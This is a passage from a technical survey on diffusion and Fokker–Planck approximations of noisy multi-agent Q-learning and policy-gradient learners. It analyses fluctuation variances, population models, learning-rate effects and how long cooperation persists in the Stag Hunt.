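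In simulations of two small processes, Forzo and colleagues found that the diffusion matched both the average path of the weights and their mean squared distance from the correct values. But their theory covers one learner with a fixed policy. When several agents learn, their policies and the correlations change with their Q-values.

### Fluctuations around a stable outcome

Near a stable resting point *x*\*, the drift is approximately −*A*(*x* − *x*\*), where the matrix *A* describes how strongly the drift pulls the learners back. The noise covariance is nearly constant there. The deviation *y* = *x* − *x*\* then follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a Wiener process with a pull towards zero:

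$$dy_\tau = -A\,y_\tau\,d\tau + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{B}}\;V^{1/2}\,dW_\tau$$

Its stationary distribution is Gaussian. Over a short time *h*, the pull reduces the covariance Σ of the deviations by *h*(*A*Σ + Σ*A*ᵀ), and the noise adds *h*(α/B)*V*. The stationary covariance is the one where these balance:

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A^{\top} = \frac{\alpha}{B}\,V$$

With a single variable, noise variance *v* and restoring force *a*, the solution is

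$$s^2 = \frac{\alpha v}{2aB}$$

Doubling the batch size or the restoring force halves the variance, and doubling α doubles it. A deviation lasts roughly 1/(α*a*) updates, so a stronger restoring force also shortens it. With several variables, the learners stray furthest in directions where the noise is strong and the restoring force is weak.

Noise can also sustain oscillations. If the drift makes learners spiral into a resting point, random updates keep pushing them back out, so they continue to circle. Galla found such oscillations in learning agents. A simulated cycle of cooperation and defection therefore does not show that the drift itself has a cycle. Changing the batch size B can help distinguish the two cases, because noise-sustained cycles shrink as 1/√B, while a stable cycle of the drift, such as the one Goll and colleagues found at high discount factors, keeps its size as the noise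 shrinks.

The formula for *s*² breaks down when the restoring force is zero, as at the threshold where an outcome loses its stability. Simulations in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (Chen, Mou and Maguluri, 2021) show that the fluctuations then need not scale with √α or be Gaussian. For a drift of −*x*³, the paper's rule for finding the right scale gives α^(1/4), which at α = 0.0001 is 0.1, ten times larger than √α.

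### An exact check with one Q-value

The accuracy of the approximation can be checked by hand for a single Q-value with independent rewards *r* of variance *v*:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

Each update multiplies the old deviation by 1 − α and adds α times the new reward's deviation. If the reward has variance *v*, the stationary variance *s*² satisfies *s*² = (1 − α)²*s*² + α²*v*, so the exact variance is α*v*/(2 − α). The diffusion approximation, which has restoring force 1, gives α*v*/2.

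| α | Exact variance for *v* = 1 | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00503 | 0.00500 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The diffusion's variance is too small by a fraction α/2. Increasing the batch size B does not correct this, because the true variance and the diffusion's variance are both proportional to 1/B. At α = 0.5, the diffusion's variance is 25% too small whether B is 1 or 1,000.

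Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the exact covariance equation for several variables. It applies to gradient descent near a minimum, where *A* is symmetric. In the notation used here it is

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A - \alpha A\Sigma A = \frac{\alpha}{B}\,V$$

The third term comes from the finite size of the steps. With one variable, the exact variance is α*v*/[*a*(2 − α*a*)B], so the diffusion approximation's error depends on the product α*a*. As this product approaches 2, the exact variance grows without limit, but the diffusion's variance stays finite. The equation requires only that the noise have finite covariance, not that it be Gaussian.

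The diffusion approximation can also get the shape of the distribution wrong. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.5. The stationary distribution of Q is then exactly uniform between 0 and 1. The approximation gives a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, which puts about 4.6% of the probability on values that Q can never reach. Correcting the variance would not remove this problem, because any Gaussian has tails beyond the range of the rewards.

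### Closeness over a fixed time and in the long run

A diffusion approximation can be close to the real learning process over a fixed period, or it can have nearly the same stationary distribution, and the two claims have separate proofs.

For the first claim, Forzo and colleagues compare the two processes over the first *T*/α updates, where *T* is a chosen rescaled time. They prove that, as long as the weights stay in a bounded region, the expected value of any sufficiently smooth function of the learner's weights differs between the processes by at most a constant times α. The result concerns averages over many runs, so the path of a single run can still differ.

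This guarantee has two gaps for predicting persistence. First, the constant depends on *T*, which must be fixed before α shrinks. But the mean time until noise carries learners out of a stable outcome grows exponentially as α/B shrinks, so for small enough α a typical collapse happens after any fixed *T*. Second, the share of runs still cooperating is not the average of a smooth function, because a run stops counting as cooperative as soon as its value gap changes sign.

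The second claim takes the limits in the opposite order. At a fixed α, the learners first run until their distribution settles, and only then does α go to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that (*x* − *x*\*)/√α then approaches a Gaussian whose covariance solves the matrix equation above. They assume independent noise and a technical uniqueness condition, which they can drop in some settings. The proof covers three kinds of drift:

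- the downhill slope of a smooth, strongly convex function, which has a single minimum;
- a linear drift with a stable resting point;
- a drift towards the output of a contraction, meaning a function that brings any two points closer together.

They point out that existing approximations of the learner's path over time do not answer this question.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, add explicit error bounds. They prove that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the distance between it and the learner's distribution shrinks by at least a fixed factor per update. The fluctuations, divided by √α, differ from a Gaussian by at most a constant times √α log(1/α). The results allow part of the noise to come from samples that depend on one another, provided that the learner's state does not influence them.

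However, these results assume that a noise-free update brings any two states closer together. This rules out a second stable outcome, because an update would leave two resting points *x* and *y* where they are, and the distance between them would not shrink. The theorems can describe fluctuations around mutual cooperation in a version of the Stag Hunt where the learners never leave mutual cooperation, but they cannot be used to predict how the learners divide their time between cooperation and defection.

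Wang and colleagues also bound the error in the probability of a deviation larger than *d*. Up to a constant factor, the long-run bound is α^(3/4) √log(1/α)/*d*. For the single Q-value with *v* = 1 and α = 0.01, a deviation of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations, and its Gaussian probability is about 10⁻¹². The bound on the error is about 0.14 times the constant, so it may be informative about ordinary fluctuations but gives almost no information about an event this rare.

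Both claims assume a constant α. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related Ornstein–Uhlenbeck limit for learning rates that shrink during training, for example as 1/*n*. The noise then fades, so a group that is cooperating late in training may keep cooperating because it has almost stopped learning.

### The noise in finite-batch Q-learning

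For Q-learning, the formula α²*V*/B needs a correction, because an action may occur many times in a batch or not at all. Geng and colleagues derive the variance of an update as follows. If each sample contains action *a* with probability π, the number of occurrences *N* in a batch follows a binomial distribution. When *N* is at least 1, the agent averages *N* errors, so the update has variance α²*v*/*N*, where *v* is the variance of a single error. When *N* is 0, the Q-value does not change. Combining these cases gives

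$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta Q(a)] = \alpha^2 v\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{N>0\}}{N}\right] + \alpha^2\delta^2\,\nu(1-\nu), \qquad \nu = 1-(1-\pi)^B$$

where δ is the average error and ν is the probability that the action occurs at least once. The first term comes from variation in the samples. The second comes from chance in whether the agent updates the action at all, and it disappears at a resting point because δ is zero there.

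If Bπ is large, the variance is close to α²*v*/(Bπ). The noise then has the α/B scaling derived above, with an extra factor of 1/π that makes it stronger for rare actions.

The table applies the exact formula to two agents that both prefer cooperation, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. It shows the stationary variance of each Q-value relative to its variance at B = 1. At a resting point, this ratio is the average of 1/*N* over the batches that contain the action.

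| Batch size | Average number of defections per batch | Q(C) | Q(D) | Q(D) by the large-batch formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 12.8 | 0.0041 | 0.085 | 0.078 |

Raising B from 1 to 16 cuts the variance of Q(C) by a factor of about 15 but that of Q(D) by only 18%. Most batches that contain a defection still contain just one, so averaging does little to reduce the noise in Q(D). The α/B scaling holds for both actions only when Bε/2 is well above 1.

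The main source of noise can therefore change with B. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1), an exploring partner lowers the reward for cooperating from 4 to 0 but the reward for defecting only from 2 to 1, so the reward for cooperating varies more. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, the standard deviations are 0.20 for Q(C) and 0.05 for Q(D). With B = 64, they are 0.026 and 0.032, so Q(D), the estimate for the rarely chosen action, is now noisier.

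Away from a resting point, the second term can dominate. If Q(D) is off by 1 in the same game, randomness in whether a defection occurs contributes about 20 times as much variance as the rewards when B = 1 and about twice as much when B = 64. Its contribution is negligible when B = 256.

### What independence leaves out

Geng and colleagues assume that the game settles into its stationary distribution between updates. Each agent then draws its B samples independently from a replay buffer, a large store of past interactions. Different agents' draws are also independent, so the covariance between their updates is zero. An agent's own updates to Q(C) and Q(D) are almost uncorrelated, because each sample contains only one of the two actions.

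Agents that learn directly from play do not satisfy the third assumption, because both learn from the same rounds. In the Stag Hunt example near mutual cooperation, large shared batches give a correlation of 0.95 between the two agents' updates to Q(D). A round where both happen to defect lowers the average reward for defecting for both of them. The correlation between updates to the two value gaps is

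$$\frac{\left[\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(R-S)+\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(T-P)\right]^2}{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(R-S)^2+\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(T-P)^2}$$

which is about 0.76 for these payoffs and ε = 0.1. The gaps therefore tend to rise and fall together. A model with independent noise gets the size of each agent's fluctuations right but understates the chance that both gaps shrink at the same time. For such agents, the covariance matrix needs entries that link one agent to the other.

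### When the state is a probability

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, by increasing an action's parameter when high reward follows it. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) approximate such learners by a diffusion with the same mean and covariance per update. The covariance is proportional to α², where α is the learning rate, and the random draw of partners contributes to it.

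Converting the equation from parameters to the cooperation probability *p* adds a term to the drift. With time counted in updates, the drift of *p* is

$$2\alpha\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta G + 2p(1-p)(1-2p)\,s_\psi^2$$

where Δ*G* is the expected reward for cooperating minus that for defecting, and $s_\psi^2$ is the variance of the update to the cooperation parameter. The second term comes from Itô's lemma, the chain rule for processes with Wiener noise. Noise moves the parameter up and down equally, but *p* is a curved function of the parameter, so equal moves up and down change *p* by different amounts. The average difference adds up over time and pushes *p* towards one half. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* reports a matching pattern for one learner with two actions. Small learning rates let the policy converge to the best action, and large ones push it away from always choosing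 the same action.

The extra term can reverse the direction of the average motion. One example is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 for mutual cooperation, 0 to a lone cooperator, 6 to a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection, played with a partner that cooperates half the time. Defecting earns 1 more on average. When *p* is small, the diffusion gives an average change in *p* of about 2α*p*²(12.5α − 1) per update. The change is −0.0175*p*² at α = 0.01 and +0.05*p*² at α = 0.1.

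Averaging the actual update over all possible outcomes gives −0.017*p*² at the smaller learning rate and +0.16*p*² at the larger one, α = 0.1. The diffusion is accurate at the smaller rate, but at the larger one it predicts only the direction of the change correctly. The average rises there because a rare act of cooperation that earns 5 multiplies *p* by about 2.7. The average log-odds of cooperating, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], still fall. The average probability can therefore rise while most runs move towards defection.

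A master equation tracks the probability of every state by adding up the flows into and out of it, without assuming that steps are small. It can rarely be solved in full, so moment closure keeps only the equations for the mean and covariance. In a nonlinear system, these equations also involve higher moments, such as skewness, which the method replaces with approximations, for example their Gaussian values. For policy-gradient learners in a two-agent game, this yields algebraic equations for the steady-state variances.

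For the single Q-value above, the method needs no closure and gives the exact variance α*v*/(2 − α). It is less suitable for games with two stable outcomes. In the Stag Hunt with ε = 0.1, the value gap settles at 1.85 under mutual cooperation and at −0.85 under mutual defection. If half the runs are near each value, the mean gap is 0.5, but hardly any run has that gap. A diffusion equation can represent both groups because it describes the whole distribution.

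## Extending the model to a large population of learners

Two Q-learners with two actions have four Q-values between them. A thousand such agents have 2,000, and a diffusion with that many variables is too large to solve. Models of large populations therefore track how the Q-values are distributed across the agents rather than each agent's values.

### From one agent's path to a density

Suppose all agents use the same learning rule and meet random opponents. The Q-values of a randomly chosen agent at time *t* then have a probability density *p*(*Q*, *t*). In a very large population, this density also gives the share of agents whose Q-values lie near *Q*, so one equation for *p* can replace a separate equation for each agent.

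Extending the model to a large population requires the agents to be almost independent. *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations* (2019) explicitly assumes that when many agents play in random pairs, the joint distribution of two opponents is the product of two copies of the same density. This assumption is reasonable if two agents who meet have rarely met before. It fails for a fixed pair, where one agent's defection can lead the other to defect.

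For a single variable, such as the value gap *z* with drift μ and noise σ, the density follows the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[\mu(z)\,p\big] + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial z^2}\big[\sigma^2(z)\,p\big]$$

The first term describes the drift. Agents pass a point *z* at the rate μ(*z*)*p*(*z*, *t*), their speed times their density. If more agents enter a narrow interval on one side than leave it on the other, the density there rises. With this term alone, agents that start with identical Q-values continue to have identical Q-values.

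The second term describes the noise, which moves an agent up or down with equal probability. A crowded interval therefore loses more agents to its emptier neighbours than it gains from them, so peaks flatten and the density widens. The factor of one half makes the widening agree with the Wiener process, which adds a variance of σ² per unit of time. Multiplying the second term by *z*² and integrating over all *z* gives σ² when σ is constant.

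If μ and σ do not change over time and no net flow of agents remains at any point, the density is stationary and has the form

$$p(z) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2(z)}\exp\left(\int^z \frac{2\mu(s)}{\sigma^2(s)}\,ds\right)$$

For a linear pull −*a*(*z* − *z*\*) and constant noise, the stationary distribution is Gaussian with variance σ²/(2*a*), as for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

In a population of learners, the drift depends on the density itself, because an agent's reward depends on the share *y* of agents who cooperate, and *y* is the average of π(C) over the density. A numerical solution therefore computes *y* from the current density, uses *y* to find the drift and noise at every point, moves the density forward by a short time, and repeats.

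### The 2019 model without noise

*Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) models Q-learners that each play *m* randomly chosen opponents per round. An agent uses one action against all of them and updates that action's Q-value with the average reward. For simplicity, the model replaces the *m* opponents with one fictitious opponent who plays the population's average policy. The drift is then the same as for Q-learners with B = 1 and γ = 0, where R̄(*a*) is the expected reward against this fictitious opponent.

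Hu and colleagues derive the population equation by counting the agents that enter and leave a small box in the space of Q-values. The equation contains only the drift term of the Fokker–Planck equation, so agents in this model can differ only because they started with different Q-values.

In simulations of 1,000 agents with α = 0.1, the average Q-values closely followed the model's predicted paths in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. The results matched whether each agent met 50 of the others or all 999.

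*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) extended the drift-only equation to other learning rules. Its theorem assumes that all agents with the same parameters receive the same reward at any given time, which rules out luck in the choice of opponents. Drift-only equations remain in use. For example, *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) derives one for Q-learners from the expected change in their Q-values.

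### Random opponents as a source of noise

An agent that meets only one or two opponents per round gets a very noisy sample of the population. In 2022, Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, added this noise to the model. They approximate each agent's Q-values by a diffusion with the drift of the 2019 model. The variance of an update has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta Q(a)] = \alpha^2\,\pi(a)\big[1-\pi(a)\big]\,\delta(a)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{m}\,\pi(a)\,v(a)$$

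Here δ(*a*) = R̄(*a*) − *Q*(*a*) is the average error of the estimate, and *v*(*a*) is the variance of the reward from a single random opponent.

The first part comes from the agent's own choice of action, as in the batch formula, and does not depend on *m*. The second part comes from the draw of opponents and shrinks as 1/*m*. The agent's own choice also links its Q-values, since updating one action means leaving the other unchanged:

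$$\mathrm{Cov}[\Delta Q(C),\Delta Q(D)] = -\alpha^2\,\pi(C)\,\pi(D)\,\delta(C)\,\delta(D)$$

Meeting more opponents can reduce the noise in Q(D) much more than enlarging a batch does. In a Stag Hunt with (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1), α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, where everyone in the population prefers cooperation, the standard deviations of Q(C) and Q(D) across agents are about 0.195 and 0.049 when *m* = 1. Both are a quarter as large when *m* = 16, whereas a batch of 16 interactions barely reduced the noise in Q(D). With *m* = 16, an agent that defects does so against all 16 opponents, so every update of Q(D) averages 16 rewards.

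### A missing factor of one half

Leung and colleagues solve the agents' diffusion together with a Fokker–Planck equation for the whole population. They define the diffusion tensor as half the covariance matrix of the noise, so the general form of their equation has no separate factor of one half. But when they insert their covariances σ*ᵢⱼ*, the printed equation has σ*ᵢⱼ* where the definition requires ½σ*ᵢⱼ*.

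The printed equation therefore describes learners whose updates have twice the correct variance. Near a stable outcome, this makes the spread of Q-values about 41% too wide. The effect on rare events is much larger, because the expected time to escape from a stable outcome grows exponentially with the inverse of the variance. Doubling the variance reduces a long escape time to roughly its square root, for example from a million updates to about a thousand. This may be only a misprint, since the reported solutions fit the simulations well, but anyone who reuses the equation should restore the missing factor of one half.

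### Four games and the effect of meeting few opponents

Leung and colleagues tested the model on four games:

| Game | Rewards | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | R = 2, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R = 3, S = 0, T = 2, P = 1 | Both hunt stag; both hunt hare; each hunts stag half the time |
| Hawk–Dove | Two hawks get −2 each, two doves 1 each; a hawk gets 2 against a dove, who gets 0 | One hawk and one dove; each plays hawk a third of the time |
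| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie | Each plays every action a third of the time |

The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 0.5 and α = 0.1. Their Q-values started either all at 0 or at 1 for the first action and 0 for the others. For each setting, Leung and colleagues compared the predicted average Q-values with results from 100 simulation runs of 2,000 agents.

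The new model was more accurate than the 2019 model in all the reported comparisons with *m* = 1 or *m* = 2. The difference was clearest in the Stag Hunt and Hawk–Dove, where the new model matched the average Q-values the population settled at and the 2019 model missed them by a wide margin. The new model was also more accurate when every agent played every other agent. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the covariance between an agent's Q-values, which the 2019 model sets to zero.

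The number of opponents, *m*, can also change the final outcome. In the Stag Hunt with all Q-values starting at 0, the population approaches an even split between stag and hare as *m* goes to infinity. With small *m*, it settles at a different split, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Leung and colleagues found a similar effect in Hawk–Dove.

The Stag Hunt result is so sensitive to *m* because the even split is only weakly stable. If a share *y* of the agents hunts stag, hunting stag earns 3*y* on average and hunting hare earns 1 + *y*, a difference of 2*y* − 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a small value gap *z* shared by all agents shifts *y* so that this difference equals *z*, apart from a term of order *z*³. The new rewards therefore maintain most of the gap, and only a weak pull of order *z*³ draws the population back toward the even split. Even modest noise can then move the population a long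 way.

The direction of the effect is less certain. According to Leung and colleagues, fewer agents hunt stag as *m* increases. A calculation from their update rule, payoffs and starting values gives the opposite result. With *m* = 1, the average probability of hunting stag falls from 50% to 49.93% after the first round. In the second round, the average Q-value of hare rises slightly more than that of stag (by 0.0707 against 0.0699), so the shift toward hare continues.

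In the long run, an agent that has bad luck with an action becomes less likely to try it again, so estimates that are too low last longer than estimates that are too high. Hunting stag yields 0 or 3 and hunting hare yields 1 or 2, so luck matters more for stag, and agents underestimate it more. The statement in the paper may be a mistake, and new simulations could settle the question quickly.

Both the 2019 and the 2022 comparisons use Q-values averaged over agents and over 100 runs. They show that the equations describe the average path of a large population, but they do not show whether the equations predict how often individual runs end in cooperation or how long cooperation lasts.

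### Noise from a finite number of agents

In an infinite population, the luck of individual agents cancels out. Random opponents can widen the density of Q-values and shift its average, but the starting density still determines the path of *y*. Two runs with the same starting density can therefore end differently only if the number of agents, N, is finite.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive this noise for agents that copy one another instead of learning Q-values. Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let T⁺(*x*) and T⁻(*x*) be the probabilities that the next update adds or removes one cooperator. Each update changes *x* by at most 1/N. Expanding the equation for the probabilities in powers of 1/N gives a Fokker–Planck equation with

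$$\mu(x) = T^+(x) - T^-(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{T^+(x)+T^-(x)}{N}$$

where one unit of time is N updates. The noise amplitude therefore shrinks as 1/√N. For example, suppose that half the agents cooperate, both actions pay equally well, and an agent copies a random other agent with probability ½. Then T⁺ = T⁻ = 1/8, and in one unit of time the share of cooperators typically moves by 5 percentage points if N = 100 and by 0.5 points if N = 10,000.

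Copying alone cannot bring back an action that nobody uses any more, so these populations eventually get stuck with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. If agents very occasionally try the other action, the population can move between the two, and it spends more time in the state that is harder to invade. Traulsen and Hauert give the ratio of the two invasion probabilities for a rule where the chance of copying is a logistic function of the payoff difference. For the Stag Hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 2, 1), the formula gives

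$$\frac{\Pr(\text{one defector takes over})}{\Pr(\text{one cooperator takes over})} = e^{-w(N-6)/2}$$

where *w* measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. With *w* = 0.1 and equally rare experiments in both directions, the long-run shares of time spent cooperating are:

| Number of agents | Long-run share of time spent cooperating |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Cooperation prevails in the long run because it is risk-dominant, meaning that learning leads to it from the larger range of starting points. Here it has a higher payoff than defection once more than a third of the agents cooperate. But a larger population takes longer to reach cooperation. The probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*w*N/6). For N = 1,000 and *w* = 0.1, this factor is about 6 in 100 million. A large population that starts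 in defection may therefore stay there throughout any feasible training run, even though its long-run share of cooperation is almost 100%.

In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm draws the same distinction for a general class of population models. A large population closely follows the deterministic equation over a fixed period, but its stationary distribution may concentrate on only a few states as the population grows.

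The two kinds of noise therefore affect different distributions:

| | Random opponents | Finite population |
|---|---|---|
| Noise amplitude | Proportional to 1/√*m* | Proportional to 1/√N |
| What fluctuates | The Q-values of each agent | The share of cooperators in the population |
| Effect on the stationary distribution | Widens the spread of Q-values across agents and can shift their average | Spreads probability over different shares of cooperators |
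| Switches of the whole population | Impossible if N is infinite | Possible, but exponentially rare as N grows |

A large population is also harder to move away from cooperation than a pair. When one of two agents starts defecting, its partner's rewards change completely. In a population of 1,000 with random opponents, one new defector changes everyone else's average reward by only about a thousandth of that amount. In the Stag Hunt above, cooperation becomes the worse choice only when more than two-thirds of the agents defect.

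### Which outcome survives small noise

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) led researchers to ask which outcome survives when noise becomes very small. Biologists at the time judged stability mainly by whether a strategy could resist a small invasion of mutants. Foster and Young pointed out that this test does not capture long-run stability when random disturbances never stop. They added Wiener noise to the replicator equation, a deterministic model in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. According to a later study by Imhof, theirs seems to be the first continuous-time replicator model based on a stochastic differential equation.

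A state can be an attractor of the deterministic equation and still fail the test of stochastic stability. In the Stag Hunt, universal cooperation and universal defection both attract nearby populations, but in the copying example only cooperation keeps a positive share of the population's time as N grows.

In Foster and Young's model, the size of the noise is a free parameter. In a population of learners, it depends on α, *m*, N and the batch size, and exploration adds more randomness.

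### Unequal learning rates

All the models above give every agent the same α. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show that this simplification can change the outcome from lasting cooperation to universal defection, even without noise in the updates.

In the large-population model, 2,500 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. An agent's reciprocity is its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and its forgiveness is its probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Both start at random values. In every step, each agent calculates exactly how small changes in these two probabilities would affect its average payoff against the whole population. It then changes them in the direction that raises this payoff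 fastest, by an amount proportional to its α.

When all agents had a learning rate of α = 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When their learning rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. Agents with this strategy almost always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections, so their payoffs are close to those of full cooperation.

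Slow learners allow cooperation to develop. Cooperating more increases an agent's payoff only against an opponent whose reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than the cost–benefit ratio, here 0.5. The random starting population does not meet this condition on average, so all agents at first reduce both their reciprocity and their forgiveness. The fast learners soon defect almost unconditionally. Against such opponents, learning reduces almost only forgiveness and hardly changes reciprocity, so slow learners that still have high reciprocity at this point become tit-for-tat players. Once there are enough of them, the other agents also gain by cooperating.

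Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the early phase is decisive by changing the learning rates once all forgiveness had disappeared. Populations that had reached this point with unequal rates still cooperated when switched to sufficiently low equal rates, while those that had reached it with equal rates still ended up defecting when switched to unequal ones.

Unequal learning rates also helped cooperation recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin took populations at generous tit-for-tat and slightly displaced the strategies of a random fraction of agents, in 500 trials for each kind of population. Reciprocity always returned to its maximum for all agents when the rates were unequal, and never for any agent when they were equal. In populations of ten agents, repeated runs under the same settings often ended differently, but with 1,000 agents the outcome was almost entirely predictable from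 the payoffs and the spread of learning rates.

A mean-field equation with a single α cannot reproduce this, because changing α only changes the speed of learning. With several learning rates, their ratios also affect the path, and replacing them with their average wrongly predicts defection. Tracking a separate density for each learning rate, with all densities sharing the same population averages, solves this problem. Wolfe and Plotkin did this without noise for 100 learning rates and found the same contrast between equal and unequal rates. In a diffusion approximation, the drift of each density would be proportional to its α and the noise variance to α².

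Lasting cooperation in a population therefore does not by itself show that noise sustains it. Noise can have a similar effect, though. When Wolfe and Plotkin added Gaussian noise to the updates of agents with equal learning rates, the population also ended near generous tit-for-tat. But among 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, about 99% fell below 5% cooperation within 1,240 steps. It is still unknown whether the noise from meeting only a few random opponents would be enough to rescue cooperation in a population with equal learning rates. Researchers could test this by keeping α equal for all agents and varying *m*.

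## Computing how long cooperation lasts: a worked Stag Hunt

With formulas for the drift and the noise, we can calculate how long learners keep cooperating. Geng and colleagues do this for the Stag Hunt, and the example below applies their calculation to the payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1) with ε = 0.1. Under the resulting formula, cooperation outlasts any feasible training run, while learners can leave defection within thousands of updates if their batches are small. However, batches that small violate one of the formula's assumptions.

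### Reducing the game to one value gap

Two learners without memory have four Q-values between them, too many for a simple formula. Geng and colleagues therefore study self-play, where one learner plays against an independent copy of its current policy. The two always prefer the same action, so their behaviour depends only on the sign of the value gap *z* = Q(C) − Q(D).

The expected reward for cooperating minus that for defecting is Δ_C against a partner who prefers cooperation and Δ_D against one who prefers defection:

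$$\Delta_C = \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(R-T) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(P-S), \qquad \Delta_D = \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(R-T) - \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(P-S)$$

For the example, Δ_C = 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85 and Δ_D = 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85.

If every batch contains both actions, γ cancels from the gap, as in the older models that update both Q-values at every step. On average, a positive gap then moves by α(Δ_C − *z*) per update and a negative gap by α(Δ_D − *z*). The gap therefore settles near Δ_C in cooperation, a distance G = 1.85 from zero, or near Δ_D in defection, where G = 0.85. The learner changes its preference when noise pushes the gap past zero.

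The noise also differs between the two outcomes. Adding the large-batch variances of the two Q-values gives a variance of α²σ²/B per update of the gap, with

$$\sigma_C^2 = \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(R-S)^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(T-P)^2, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(R-S)^2 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-P)^2$$

In each formula, the first term comes from Q(C) and the second from Q(D):

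| Preferred action | Distance G | Noise from Q(C) | Noise from Q(D) | Total σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Defect | 0.85 | 15.20 | 0.05 | 15.25 |

When an agent prefers defection, nearly all the noise comes from Q(C), because that estimate is based on few samples and each reward is either 4 or 0. An agent that prefers cooperation has equally few samples of defection, but those rewards are always 2 or 1, so its estimate of Q(D) varies much less.

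In the rescaled time τ, which is α times the number of updates, the gap follows a diffusion with two pieces:

$$dz_\tau = \begin{cases}(\Delta_C - z_\tau)\,d\tau + \sqrt{\alpha/B}\;\sigma_C\,dW_\tau & \text{if } z_\tau>0\\[2pt] (\Delta_D - z_\tau)\,d\tau + \sqrt{\alpha/B}\;\sigma_D\,dW_\tau & \text{if } z_\tau<0\end{cases}$$

Each piece is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a restoring force of 1.

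### The expected time to reach a gap of zero

Let *y* be the distance of the gap from zero, and let *m*(*y*) be the average time until the gap first reaches zero. Over a short time *h*, the distance changes by (G − *y*)*h* on average, plus noise with variance (α/B)σ²*h*. The average remaining time has to fall by exactly *h*, which gives the equation

$$(G-y)\,m'(y) + \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2B}\,m''(y) = -1$$

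The two conditions are *m*(0) = 0 and *m*′(*y*) → 0 as *y* → ∞. The second holds because the drift quickly brings back a learner that starts far out, so starting even further out adds almost no time.

Multiplying the equation by exp[−B(*y* − G)²/(ασ²)] turns its left side into the derivative of a single expression. Integrating once gives *m*′, and integrating again from 0 to G gives the expected time for a learner that starts at its resting point:

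$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_0] = \sqrt{\pi}\int_0^{U} e^{u^2}\,[1+\operatorname{erf}(u)]\,du, \qquad U = \frac{G}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\alpha}}$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *u* grows. For defection with B = 16 and α = 0.1, U is 2.75 and the expected time is about 1,370 units of rescaled time. Each unit is 1/α = 10 updates, so this is about 13,700 updates, or about 220,000 interactions.

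*Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) derives the mean passage time of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process differently. It uses the Fokker–Planck equation to find the probability that the process has not yet reached a threshold, then averages over the passage times. It uses the result as a reference for testing numerical methods on rare events.

### Why the logarithm grows as BG²/(ασ²)

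When U is well above 1, e^(u²) rises so steeply that almost all of the integral comes from its upper end. The expected time is then close to √π e^(U²)/U, and its logarithm grows as

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\tau_0] \sim \frac{BG^2}{\alpha\sigma^2}$$

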